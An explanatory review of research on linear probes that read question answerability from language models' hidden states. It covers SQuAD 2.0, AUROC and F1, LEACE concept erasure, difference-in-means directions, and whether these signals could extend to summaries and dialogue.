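# Do internal answerability signals found in extractive question answering carry over to summaries, dialogue and other open-ended text?

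## What answerability means and how it is read from a model's internal states

A question is answerable if the text supplied with it contains enough information to answer it. That text might be a contract, a web page or a patient's notes. When the information is missing, a language model will often produce an answer anyway. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found that the numbers inside a model differ between answerable and unanswerable questions even when the model invents an answer. Their work, like most work on this signal, uses extractive question answering, in which a system answers a question from a supplied passage and the answer is either a short piece of that passage or absent from it. Summaries, conversation and long explanations differ in that they allow many acceptable responses. Whether the signal is informative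 for these tasks depends first on what it measures.

### Questions that a passage does not answer

The best-known dataset of this kind, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), originally had no unanswerable questions. It contained 107,785 questions on passages from 536 Wikipedia articles, and the answer to every question was a span, meaning a continuous segment of the passage. Spans are easier to score than free-form answers. But since a correct span always existed, a system could do well by picking the span that looked most related to the question, without checking that the passage supported it.

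Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tried to close that loophole with SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that crowdworkers wrote to be unanswerable. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, since otherwise counting shared words would reveal that it was unanswerable. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question required. For example, one paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give. The plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

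About half of all wrong answers to SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, from people and systems alike, exactly matched the plausible but wrong answer in the paragraph. The best system tested at the time scored 66.3 on a 100-point measure of word overlap, against 89.5 for people, and a program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9. Those scores are now dated, but probing studies use the dataset's labels. In a hand check of 100 unanswerable questions, 21% came from swapping a name, number or date, 20% from using an antonym and 9% from adding or removing a negation, while 7% turned out to be answerable. So about half the sample consists of near misses, questions that would match a sentence in the paragraph but for one detail. In principle, a classifier trained on these labels could score well by detecting near misses rather than missing information in general, and it would then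 have no near miss to detect in a request for a summary.

### One passage, three requests

Take an invented passage about a town library:

> The Harwick town library reopened in March 2019 after two years of repairs. The architect Ruth Penn designed its new reading room. The library opens from Tuesday to Saturday, and the children's room on the ground floor has a story hour every Saturday at ten.

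A user might follow it with the question "Who reads at the story hour?" This would fit well in SQuAD 2.0 because it is on topic and the text names a person, Ruth Penn, whom a careless reader could mistake for the answer. Another user might write "Summarise this." A third, chatting about weekend plans, might write "We'll be in Harwick on Saturday with two small children. Should we take them there?"

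Suppose further that in Harwick itself a librarian called Tom Hale reads the stories, the library has a café, and the passage has the year wrong, because the library really reopened in 2018. Some possible responses then come out like this:

| Request | Response | Passage sufficient? | Response supported by the passage? | Response true? | Model declines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads? | "Ruth Penn." | No | No | No | No |
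| Who reads? | "Tom Hale." | No | No | Yes | No |
| Who reads? | "The passage has no information on that." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise this. | "The library reopened in 2019." | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Summarise this. | "The library has a café." | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Should we take them? | "Yes, there is a story hour at ten." | Unclear | In part | In part | No |

Answerability, shown in the "Passage sufficient?" column, is a property of the input, so it stays the same however the model responds. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) gives each pair of a context *c* and a question *q* a label *y*, which is 1 if the question is unanswerable from the context and 0 if it is answerable. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, in which a context is sufficient if some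 plausible answer to the question exists given the information in the context. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the true answer, and the context may even contain a wrong one. "When did the library reopen?" is therefore answerable from the Harwick passage, and the answer is 2019.

Grounding is a property of the response, which is grounded when the supplied context supports its claims. The café example fails this test even though the café exists. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) also note that additions with no support in the source can still be factually accurate. The wrong year passes the grounding test but is false. In another survey, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish an answer's correctness from its faithfulness to the context when discussing what an uncertainty score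 should track. They report that most studies choose correctness, often without stating how they decide what counts as correct.

Abstention, the last column, is behaviour. A model can decline a question that the passage answers or answer one that it doesn't, and the rate at which models decline also depends on factors other than answerability. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no context and on 18.6% when it had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, even though much of the retrieved text was insufficient to answer the questions. Truth also differs from answerability in the same data, since the stronger models gave correct answers in 35–62% of the cases where the context was insufficient, some through lucky guesses and many through what they had learned in training.

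The remaining cells are marked "unclear". Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some of the unanswerable questions in NewsQA, an earlier dataset, were really requests for a summary, and classed them as out of scope. Joren and colleagues list summarisation among the limits of their own study, giving the example of a request to summarise reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca when the context may or may not contain such reviews. In that example, specific information could be missing. "Summarise this" requires only the text the model is given, while the question about the children requires a judgement that the passage informs but does not settle.

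### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector called the hidden state, usually a few thousand numbers long. A 32-layer model produces 6,400 of these vectors for a 200-token prompt, so anyone reading information from them has to choose a layer and a token position.

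Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update from one layer to the next as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the state of token *i* after layer *l*, $a_i^l$ is what attention adds and $f_i^l$ is what a small feed-forward network adds. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. The model compares token *i* with itself and with every earlier token, turns the strength of each match into a weight, and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Later tokens contribute nothing. This has a consequence for the library example: if the question comes after the passage, the model computes all its states over the passage before the question exists for it, so those states cannot reveal whether the question is answerable. The signal can only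 appear once the question is in.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from such states. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind on image models and compared their probes to thermometers, placed at many points in a network without affecting it. They trained the probes separately and left the model alone. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and squeezes it into a value between 0 and 1:

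$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, and training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. For example, if the hidden state has only two numbers, *h* = (2, −1), and the trained probe has *w* = (0.8, 0.5) and *b* = −0.3, the score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.3 = 0.8 and *p* is about 0.69. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe labels this input unanswerable. For another input with *h* = (−1, 1), the score is −0.6 and *p* is about 0.35, so the probe labels it answerable. Lavi and colleagues use a variant in which *w* is a single direction of length 1 and the score is just the dot product of *h* and *w*. They choose the cut-off separately on held-out examples.

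The passage and the question together determine whether the question is answerable, so that information is in the text before the model processes it. Alain and Bengio point out that later layers of a network add no new information about the input but can rearrange it into a form that a linear classifier can use. A successful probe therefore shows that the model has done some of this rearranging. It does not show that the model uses the result when it writes, and Slobodkin and colleagues state that information can be present in a hidden state but irrelevant to behaviour. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and warns that it has several known shortcomings.

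### Before the response or after it

Lavi and colleagues read the hidden state at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the response. Slobodkin and colleagues read the last layer's hidden state at the first token the model generates. Both positions are at the boundary between input and output, which suits answerability.

Probes that read the state just before the response are much less suited to grounding. Suppose a model writes ten summaries of the Harwick passage from the same prompt, with some randomness in its word choice, and four of them mention a café. The state just before the response is identical in all ten runs because it depends only on the prompt, so a probe there must give all ten summaries the same score. That score might be useful for detecting that the prompt tends to produce unsupported claims, but it can't identify the four summaries that mention the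 café.

A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the response can, in principle, draw on the passage, the request and every word of the summary. But if the response is "The passage has no information on that", a probe meant to detect unanswerable questions can succeed by recognising the wording of a refusal, in which case it measures abstention rather than answerability.

Liang and colleagues argue that the point of observation determines which targets an estimator can recover. They apply this principle to stages of the computation, from the updates inside a layer through hidden states and token probabilities to the meanings of whole answers. It also applies to positions in the text.

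### AUROC and F1

Researchers mostly report one of two numbers for a probe. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose three unanswerable questions, the positive cases here, score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The unanswerable question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

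Computing F1 requires a cut-off. At 0.5, the probe flags the questions with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 as unanswerable. Two of those three flags are right, so precision is 2/3. The probe flags two of the three unanswerable questions, so recall is also 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also 2/3, or about 0.67.

AUROC and F1 can diverge sharply on new data. Halving all five scores preserves their order, so AUROC is still 0.83. But every score is now below the 0.5 cut-off, so the probe flags nothing and F1 drops to zero. A low F1 on an unfamiliar dataset may therefore mean that the signal is gone, or only that the cut-off is in the wrong place.

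F1 also refers to three different measures. Slobodkin and colleagues compute it with "unanswerable" as the positive class, while Lavi and colleagues also report a macro-average, the mean of the F1 for each class. In the SQuAD papers, F1 measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of a reference answer. For example, "Monsoon trough" against the reference "movement of the monsoon trough" has perfect precision and, since the measure ignores articles, a recall of 2/4, which again gives an F1 of 0.67. The SQuAD 2.0 scores of 66.3 and 89.5 use this word-overlap F1, with full marks for declining an unanswerable question and zero for any other response to it.

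### What would have to transfer

A probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 will output a number for any prompt, including "Summarise this," but it is unclear what that number would mean for a summary. It might still measure whether the context is sufficient for the request, which makes reasonable sense for the family deciding about Saturday but little sense for the plain summary. It might instead predict grounding, so that prompts with high scores tend to produce summaries with unsupported details, such as the café. That would show a relationship between answerability and grounding, but even a probe that classifies every question correctly could fail to predict grounding.

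A researcher could also train a new probe from scratch on summaries that annotators have marked as supported or unsupported. If that works, the method has carried over, but the answerability signal may not have. Whether there is transfer therefore depends on which property has to carry over (answerability, grounding, truth or the tendency to abstain) and whether it has to reach new question sets, new kinds of request, or responses that the model has already written.

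## Probing and erasure experiments on reading comprehension

Slobodkin and colleagues claim that a model can register a question as unanswerable while still inventing an answer. They tested this by changing the prompt, searching the replies that the model had considered but not given, training a linear probe on its hidden states, and then removing what the probe had found to see whether the model behaved differently. The first three tests can show that the information is present in the model, but only the removal bears on whether the model uses it.

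### Models, datasets and scoring

The three models were Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). Their developers had tuned them to follow written instructions, and all three are now several generations old. Each model received a passage and a question from one of three datasets.

SQuAD 2.0 already had suitable unanswerable questions, but Slobodkin and colleagues had to build many of the unanswerable items for the other two datasets. Natural Questions pairs each Google query with an article, in which annotators marked a paragraph that answers the query and, where possible, a short answer inside it. The researchers used the marked paragraph as the passage for answerable items. For unanswerable items, they used the other paragraph from the same article that was closest in meaning to the question according to Sentence-BERT, a model that represents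 similar texts as similar vectors.

MuSiQue questions take several steps to answer. To name the wife of the American president born in Hawaii, a reader has to identify the president and then his wife, and the passage needs a supporting paragraph for each step. In the unanswerable items, at least one of these paragraphs is missing. Slobodkin and colleagues replaced each missing paragraph with the paragraph most similar to the step left unsupported.

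Any attempted answer, right or wrong, counted as "answerable", and a reply such as "N/A" or "I don't know" counted as "unanswerable". F1 for unanswerable questions, given here on a scale of 0 to 100, depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. That share was 5,945 of 11,873 in the SQuAD test set, 7,719 of 11,208 in Natural Questions and 1,316 of 3,266 in MuSiQue. A program that declined every question would have perfect recall and precision equal to that share, so its F1 would be about 67 on SQuAD, 82 on Natural Questions and 57 on MuSiQue. Slobodkin and colleagues don't give this baseline, but some of their results look different when compared with it.

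| Dataset (F1 for always declining) | Model | Replies, plain prompt | Replies, with hint | Probe, first layer | Probe, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (67) | Flan-T5-xxl | 37.3 | 91.5 | 40.1 | 89.9 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 39.4 | 90.4 |
| | OPT-IML | 43.9 | 85.4 | 48.4 | 82.8 |
| Natural Questions (82) | Flan-T5-xxl | 5.7 | 85.6 | 23.0 | 86.1 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 42.2 | 87.3 |
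| | OPT-IML | 21.8 | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.5 |
| MuSiQue (57) | Flan-T5-xxl | 8.2 | 74.7 | 47.4 | 77.5 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 6.8 | 67.3 | 15.1 | 78.3 |
| | OPT-IML | 17.1 | 54.1 | 45.6 | 75.5 |

Both probe columns are for the plain prompt.

### A prompt that mentions unanswerability

With a plain prompt, the models almost always answered. Flan-T5-xxl scored an F1 of 5.7 on Natural Questions, which means it declined roughly 3% of the unanswerable questions. When Slobodkin and colleagues added the instruction "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'," the same model's F1 rose by 80 points.

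How often a model declines to answer depends a good deal on how it is asked, even when the passages and questions stay the same. On a small development set of SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-xxl gave the correct reply 85.0% of the time when the hint asked for "unanswerable" and 60.5% when it asked for "IDK". When the prompt also contained two worked examples, Flan-T5-xxl scored 74.2 on MuSiQue with a hint in the instructions and 51.3 with an unanswerable example but no such instruction. OPT-IML, given both the hint and the unanswerable example, scored only 27.5 on that dataset.

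The hint also lowered the word-overlap score on answerable questions by 8.3% on average across models and datasets. For Flan-T5-xxl on Natural Questions, it fell from 80.0 to 68.2. The hinted scores on Natural Questions, 84 to 86, are barely above the 82 that a model would get by declining everything, but such a model would have scored zero on the answerable questions, where Flan-T5-xxl still scored 68.2.

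So the models can tell many of these questions apart when prompted to check. They may not do so without the hint, because it is part of the input and can change how the model processes the passage and the question.

### Searching the beam for a refusal

In the second test, Slobodkin and colleagues kept the instructions unchanged and examined replies that the model had nearly given. In beam search, a model extends several candidate replies at once, keeps the *k* most probable at each step and outputs the best one at the end. The researchers searched all *k* finished candidates for a refusal and counted the question as declined if they found one, a method they call the relaxed beam. As they increased *k*, up to seven, they found refusals more often.

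A wide enough beam might contain a refusal for almost any question, so the increase alone proves little. The relaxed rule also has to be tested on answerable questions, where refusals would replace correct answers. For Flan-T5-xxl on SQuAD with seven candidates, the rule lowered the share of exactly correct answers only from 81.8% to 80.5%. The losses were larger on the harder datasets, up to about 8 points for OPT-IML on MuSiQue. Some of those refusals may reflect a difficult question rather than a missing answer.

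One of the main results for this test is doubtful. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD with three candidates, Slobodkin and colleagues report that the relaxed beam raised detection F1 from 50.1 to 65.4. They also report question-answering scores for both settings, where the model gets credit on an unanswerable question only if it declines to answer. The averages over all questions and over the answerable ones imply that the model declined about 34% of unanswerable questions with the ordinary beam and about 35% with the relaxed one. At 35% recall, F1 cannot exceed 52 even with perfect precision. If the question-answering scores are right, the relaxed beam added very little in this case.

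### A linear probe on the first token

For each model and dataset, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on 800 examples, half of them unanswerable. The probes worked better on the last layer's state for the first generated token than on the average of that layer's states over all generated tokens.

With the plain prompt, the probe scored between 75.5 and 90.4. On MuSiQue, Flan-T5-xxl's replies to the same prompt scored 8.2, while the probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values for its first token, scored 77.5. This gap would not appear if the model were simply unable to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Adding the hint changed most probe scores by a point or less, although OPT-IML's rose from 75.5 to 84.9 on MuSiQue.

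The margin is narrower on Natural Questions, where the probes scored 85.5 to 87.3 and constant refusal would have scored 82. A probe trained on balanced data is unlikely to reach those scores by refusing everything, so the scores reflect some discrimination, but F1 makes it hard to tell how much. AUROC would have been a better measure because it does not depend on the share of unanswerable questions.

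The choice of layer also complicates interpretation. A model turns its last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, using one weighted sum per token. A linear probe on that state can therefore detect that "unanswerable" or a similar word was a strong runner-up. This would reflect a tendency to abstain that was weaker than the tendency to invent an answer, and need not involve any separate record of whether the passage is sufficient. Slobodkin and colleagues' plots of the hidden states fit this reading fairly well. They projected the states onto the three directions of greatest variation and found that the unanswerable questions the model had answered lay between the answerable questions and the ones it had correctly declined. They interpret this intermediate position as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

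### What erasure adds

To test whether the model uses the answerability information that a probe detects, Slobodkin and colleagues edited the hidden state so that a linear probe could no longer detect it, then let the model continue generating text. If the model had not been using this information, its replies should have stayed much the same.

Their method came from *LEACE* (2023), whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure. It makes the smallest change to the states, on average, that leaves no correlation between any of their numbers and the label. For a yes-or-no label, this means that the average answerable state and the average unanswerable state coincide. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the edit as

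$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (x - \mu)$$

where *x* is a hidden state, *μ* is the average state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. Reading from right to left, the formula first rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* then picks out the one direction along which the two class averages differ, and the last factor undoes the rescaling before the subtraction.

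Suppose each state consists of two numbers that vary independently of each other. The average answerable state is (1, 1), the average unanswerable state is (3, 1), and there are equally many of each, so *μ* = (2, 1). The classes differ on average only in the first number, so erasure sets that number to 2 in every state and leaves the second unchanged. Both (3.4, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2) become (2, 0.2). A linear probe trained in the usual way on the edited states can do no better than one that ignores them.

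Slobodkin and colleagues fitted this edit on Flan-UL2's states for SQuAD training questions, with the plain prompt, and applied it at the first step of generation on the test questions. Detection F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2 with the ordinary beam, and from the doubtful 65.4 to 32.7 with the relaxed beam. By the same arithmetic as before, the ordinary-beam scores imply that the model declined about 34% of unanswerable questions without the edit and about 19% with it. This shows, as a probe score could not, that the direction separating the two kinds of question affects whether the model declines.

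This result comes from one model on one dataset, and refusals did not disappear, perhaps partly because LEACE removes only linear information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a toy example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after the edit. Similarly, suppose answerable states are split evenly between −1 and 1 along some line and unanswerable states lie at 0. The averages are equal, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but distance from zero still separates the two groups. Some linear information can also survive. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even when the averages are equal, some weighted sums can still rank cases better than chance, as measured by AUROC.

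The location of the edit also limits the conclusion. The model uses the last layer's state at the first step only to pick the first token, so the edit could change only how the reply began, which is often enough to turn "unanswerable" into a guess. The experiment connects the separating direction to the choice of whether to refuse, but it can't show where the model detects that the answer is missing, or whether an earlier signal of answerability drives that choice.

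Slobodkin and colleagues also don't report what happens after removing an unrelated direction, a control that can matter a great deal. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares three removal methods and reports that, with an older one called INLP, random removals affected the main task more than the targeted removal did in two of three cases. This never happened with LEACE, so removing a random direction would probably have done less damage than the targeted removal here as well. But the edit did have some effect on answerable questions, which it should have left unchanged, with exact answers falling from 87.1% to 82.0%.

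A more basic difficulty is that erasure also removes features correlated with the label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a result of this kind for INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it finds. Even when the concept's own features identify it perfectly, the probe gives weight to other features if they correlate with the label in the cases nearest the boundary. In their example, a model classifies people's professions without using gender. A gender probe also picks up some information about profession, so removing what it found damages the profession classifier, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on gender.

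LEACE doesn't train a probe, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But it removes every linear correlation with the label, so its results can be misread in the same way. If unanswerable questions in SQuAD tend to clash with a nearby sentence in the passage, for example because a date was swapped, the edit removes the signal from that clash along with any more general signal of unanswerability. The fall in refusals then shows that the model used something the edit removed, but not which signal it was.

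### Could the probe be reading topic?

The same worry applies more strongly to the other two datasets because of how Slobodkin and colleagues built them. An answerable Natural Questions item pairs the question with the paragraph that annotators chose for it, and an unanswerable item pairs it with a substitute. If the substitutes are on average slightly further off topic, a probe could score well by detecting how closely the passage and question match in topic, rather than whether the passage contains the answer.

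Some sample items in their prompts make this easy to imagine. One MuSiQue question asks for the business category of Crawford House, in the same city as the radio station WODS. Its passage includes paragraphs on the Boston station, the American embassy in Jakarta and a college in Salt Lake City. Other items have passages much closer to the question's subject, such as a paragraph about *The Ranch* for a Natural Questions query about when the show's next series comes out.

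Some older evidence suggests that swapped paragraphs make the task easier. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested systems on SQuAD questions paired with other paragraphs from the same article, which they selected by word overlap. The best system scored 83.0 on that mix and 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0, which has human-written unanswerable questions. They also found that the selected paragraph is often not very relevant when there are few to choose from. Sentence-BERT may well find closer matches than word overlap, but for Natural Questions it was also limited to paragraphs from a single article.

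Question wording could also help a probe. *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering* (2019) reports 7,830 development queries in Natural Questions, and Slobodkin and colleagues drew 7,719 unanswerable items from that set. They therefore seem to have paired nearly every query with a wrong paragraph, including most of the 3,489 that also appear with the right one. The wording of those repeated queries can't reveal the label, because each occurs with both labels. But more than 4,200 queries would appear only as unanswerable, and if their style differs from the rest, a probe could learn that difference.

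The first-layer baseline doesn't show whether the probe detects true answerability or only a topical mismatch. At that layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is, because attention has not yet brought in anything from the passage or the question. The low scores there, between 15 and 48, show that the token alone doesn't predict the label well. A topical mismatch is a relation between passage and question, so a probe could not detect it at that layer any more than it could detect true answerability.

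SQuAD 2.0 is much better evidence against the objection. Its unanswerable questions had to be relevant to their paragraphs, so the probes, which still scored 82.8 to 90.4, can hardly be relying on passages about the wrong subject. They may instead be detecting passages that nearly answer the question. The erasure result also comes from SQuAD.

Slobodkin and colleagues tested each probe on the datasets it was not trained on and found that scores dropped but stayed well above those of the first-layer probes. They conclude that the probes largely identify an abstract answerability signal, not just features peculiar to one dataset. Transfer between Natural Questions and MuSiQue is weak evidence for this, because the unanswerable items in both contain substituted paragraphs, so a probe that detected only off-topic passages could also transfer. Transfer to or from SQuAD is stronger evidence, because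 such a probe should do badly on SQuAD's unanswerable questions, which were written to be on topic. However, beating the first-layer probes is a weak test, since a program that always declines to answer would also beat all of them.

A replication on newer models, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), provides stronger evidence. Its probes transferred between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue in both directions in all six models, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. The MuSiQue items were minimal pairs, two items as alike as possible except that only one is answerable, so question wording is an unlikely explanation. A crude topic detector would also struggle to reach such scores on SQuAD. The probes may still measure how well a question fits its passage in a graded way, with off-topic paragraphs as large misfits and SQuAD's altered details as small ones. One could check this directly by training a classifier on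 the Sentence-BERT similarity alone, or by matching the answerable and unanswerable items on it, and seeing how much of the probe's advantage remains, but Slobodkin and colleagues report neither test.

### Only questions with a supplied passage

Slobodkin and colleagues describe their probe results as a lower bound, because a model may also encode answerability in ways that no linear probe can detect. They are right about this limit of linear probes. But if a probe also relies on topic or wording, its score can overstate how much the model encodes about answerability itself.

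They call the work preliminary and warn against treating it as a general solution to hallucination, even within question answering. All their experiments supply a passage with the question, and they leave the open-domain setting, in which a model has to answer without a passage, to later research. Even that setting consists of questions, most with short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, so it is still quite different from asking for a summary.

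## Transfer across question sets and kinds of unanswerable question

A probe that works only on its own training dataset is unlikely to work on summaries, so the signal first has to carry over to new questions. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes lost accuracy on other datasets. Lavi and colleagues looked for a version of the signal that would transfer better, computing a single direction from two averages instead of training a classifier. They tested it on four sets of questions with passages, then on two sets whose questions are unanswerable for other reasons, such as being a matter of taste or resting on a false premise.

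### One direction from two averages

Lavi and colleagues ran answerable and unanswerable questions through a model and recorded the hidden state at every layer *ℓ* and at each formatting token *p* before the response. For each layer and token, they subtracted the average answerable state from the average unanswerable one:

$$v_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h^{(j)}_{\ell,p} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{(i)}_{\ell,p}$$

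Here *M* is the number of unanswerable questions and *N* is the number of answerable ones. Researchers call this vector the difference in means. In the earlier two-number example of erasure, the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference in means is (2, 0).

This gives one candidate direction per layer and token. To choose among them, Lavi and colleagues used steering. They added each candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and token, on questions held out for this purpose, and measured how likely the model then was to begin its reply with "un". In both of their models, this is the first token of "unanswerable", and every prompt told the model to reply with that word if the passage didn't contain the answer. The score is the average log-odds of the token over *K* questions:

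$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\log p^{(i)}_{\text{un}} - \log\left(1 - p^{(i)}_{\text{un}}\right)\right]$$

A probability of 0.1 contributes −2.2 to this average, 0.5 contributes 0 and 0.9 contributes 2.2. The candidate with the highest score becomes the answerability direction. For Llama 3 8B, it always came from layer 16 of 32 at the last formatting token. For Gemma 3 12B, it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48.

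To classify a new question, they use this direction as a linear probe at the chosen layer and token, and a score above the cut-off means "unanswerable". They pick the cut-off whose true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) come closest to perfect, minimising

$$\sqrt{(1 - \text{TPR})^2 + \text{FPR}^2}$$

For example, a cut-off that catches 80% of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 15% of answerable ones has a distance of 0.25. It ranks above one that catches 90% but wrongly flags 30%, which has a distance of about 0.32.

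The direction that steers a model best may not be the best detector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means than those that worked best for detection. They did not test answerability in supplied passages. The gap was less clear for a related concept, whether a model could reach a correct answer at all.

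### Results on four question sets

The four datasets were SQuAD 2.0, Slobodkin and colleagues' versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue, and RepLiQA. Human writers produced RepLiQA's documents so that they would not be on the web, which prevents a model from answering from memory. Lavi and colleagues took 4,000 questions from each dataset, half unanswerable. They used 1,200 to compute the direction, 800 to select it and set the cut-off, and 2,000 for testing. For comparison, they trained a logistic-regression classifier on hidden states.

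The table shows macro-average F1, where random guessing would score about 50. Each figure in the last three columns is the average for the three classifiers or directions from the other datasets.

| Model | Tested on | Own classifier | Own direction | Other datasets' classifiers | Other datasets' directions | The same, with new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SQuAD 2.0 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 81.9 |
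| | RepLiQA | 98.1 | 96.4 | 70.7 | 82.6 | 91.5 |
| | Natural Questions | 81.4 | 78.6 | 67.8 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| | MuSiQue | 83.0 | 77.1 | 65.0 | 52.7 | 76.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | SQuAD 2.0 | 85.9 | 84.2 | 62.4 | 74.3 | 77.6 |
| | RepLiQA | 98.0 | 89.0 | 75.7 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| | Natural Questions | 83.2 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| | MuSiQue | 83.8 | 75.9 | 66.4 | 57.9 | 74.3 |

On its own dataset, the classifier always scores higher than the direction, though often by only a few points. On the other datasets, the direction does better in three cases out of four. The exception is MuSiQue, where the classifier leads by 12 points on Llama and 8 on Gemma. Averaged over all the transfers, the direction leads by only 3 points on Llama and 4 on Gemma.

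Lavi and colleagues also report a much larger gap in recall on unanswerable questions, which drops by 30.2 points on unseen datasets for the classifier and only 7.4 for the direction. A method can raise this recall by flagging nearly every question as unanswerable. Llama's direction from SQuAD flags 97.9% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, but also 83.6% of the answerable ones. In macro-average F1, the classifier loses about 20 points and the direction about 12.

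A toy example suggests why a simple difference in means might transfer better in general and still fail on MuSiQue. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 2 for unanswerable questions and 0 for answerable ones, plus a disturbance that grows with passage length. The second number is the disturbance alone. If passages are equally long in both classes, the difference in means is (2, 0), which gives the second number no weight. A trained classifier does better on this data by learning weights close to (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the disturbance.

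If the second number also varies with writing style in a dataset, the classifier's score picks up this irrelevant variation, while the direction's score doesn't. But on a dataset with longer passages, the direction's scores all rise and the classifier's don't change. MuSiQue's passages join several paragraphs, so something similar could be happening there, though Lavi and colleagues don't test this. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) offers some support for the first effect. In its experiments, answerability judgements trained into a model picked up features of the source domain and got worse on new data.

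### Moving the cut-off

If every score in a new dataset is higher by the same amount, the signal still ranks the questions equally well, but the old cut-off may misclassify more of them. Suppose four answerable questions score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four unanswerable ones score 4, 5, 7 and 8. If each answerable question is paired with each unanswerable one, the unanswerable question scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, so AUROC is 0.875. A cut-off of 3.5 classifies seven of the eight questions correctly.

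In the new dataset, every score is 5 points higher. The answerable questions score 6, 7, 8 and 11, and the unanswerable ones 9, 10, 12 and 13. The order hasn't changed, so AUROC is still 0.875. But all eight scores are now above 3.5, so the classifier flags every question as unanswerable and gets only four right, no better than chance. With a new cut-off of 8.5, it gets seven right again.

MuSiQue shows a similar pattern. Lavi and colleagues report that Llama's SQuAD direction, used with the SQuAD cut-off, correctly classifies only 16.4% of MuSiQue's answerable questions. With a cut-off set on MuSiQue, it correctly classifies 77.2% of them and 76.7% of the unanswerable ones. In the reverse transfer, from MuSiQue to SQuAD, the MuSiQue cut-off is too high and identifies only 18.5% of unanswerable questions, as one would expect if MuSiQue's scores are generally higher. A cut-off set on SQuAD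 identifies 78.1%.

After the cut-off is recalibrated, directions from other datasets score on average only 2.6 points below a dataset's own direction. The cut-off does not explain all of the loss, however. Even after recalibration, Gemma's direction from MuSiQue scores 72.5 on SQuAD, against 84.2 for SQuAD's own direction. The published figures conflict for Llama's direction from Natural Questions when tested on MuSiQue. An appendix table in the preprint implies a recalibrated score of about 58, while the heat map in the version that Lavi and colleagues published in 2026 gives 77.1. The higher figure is probably right, since the overall average in the same appendix matches the heat map.

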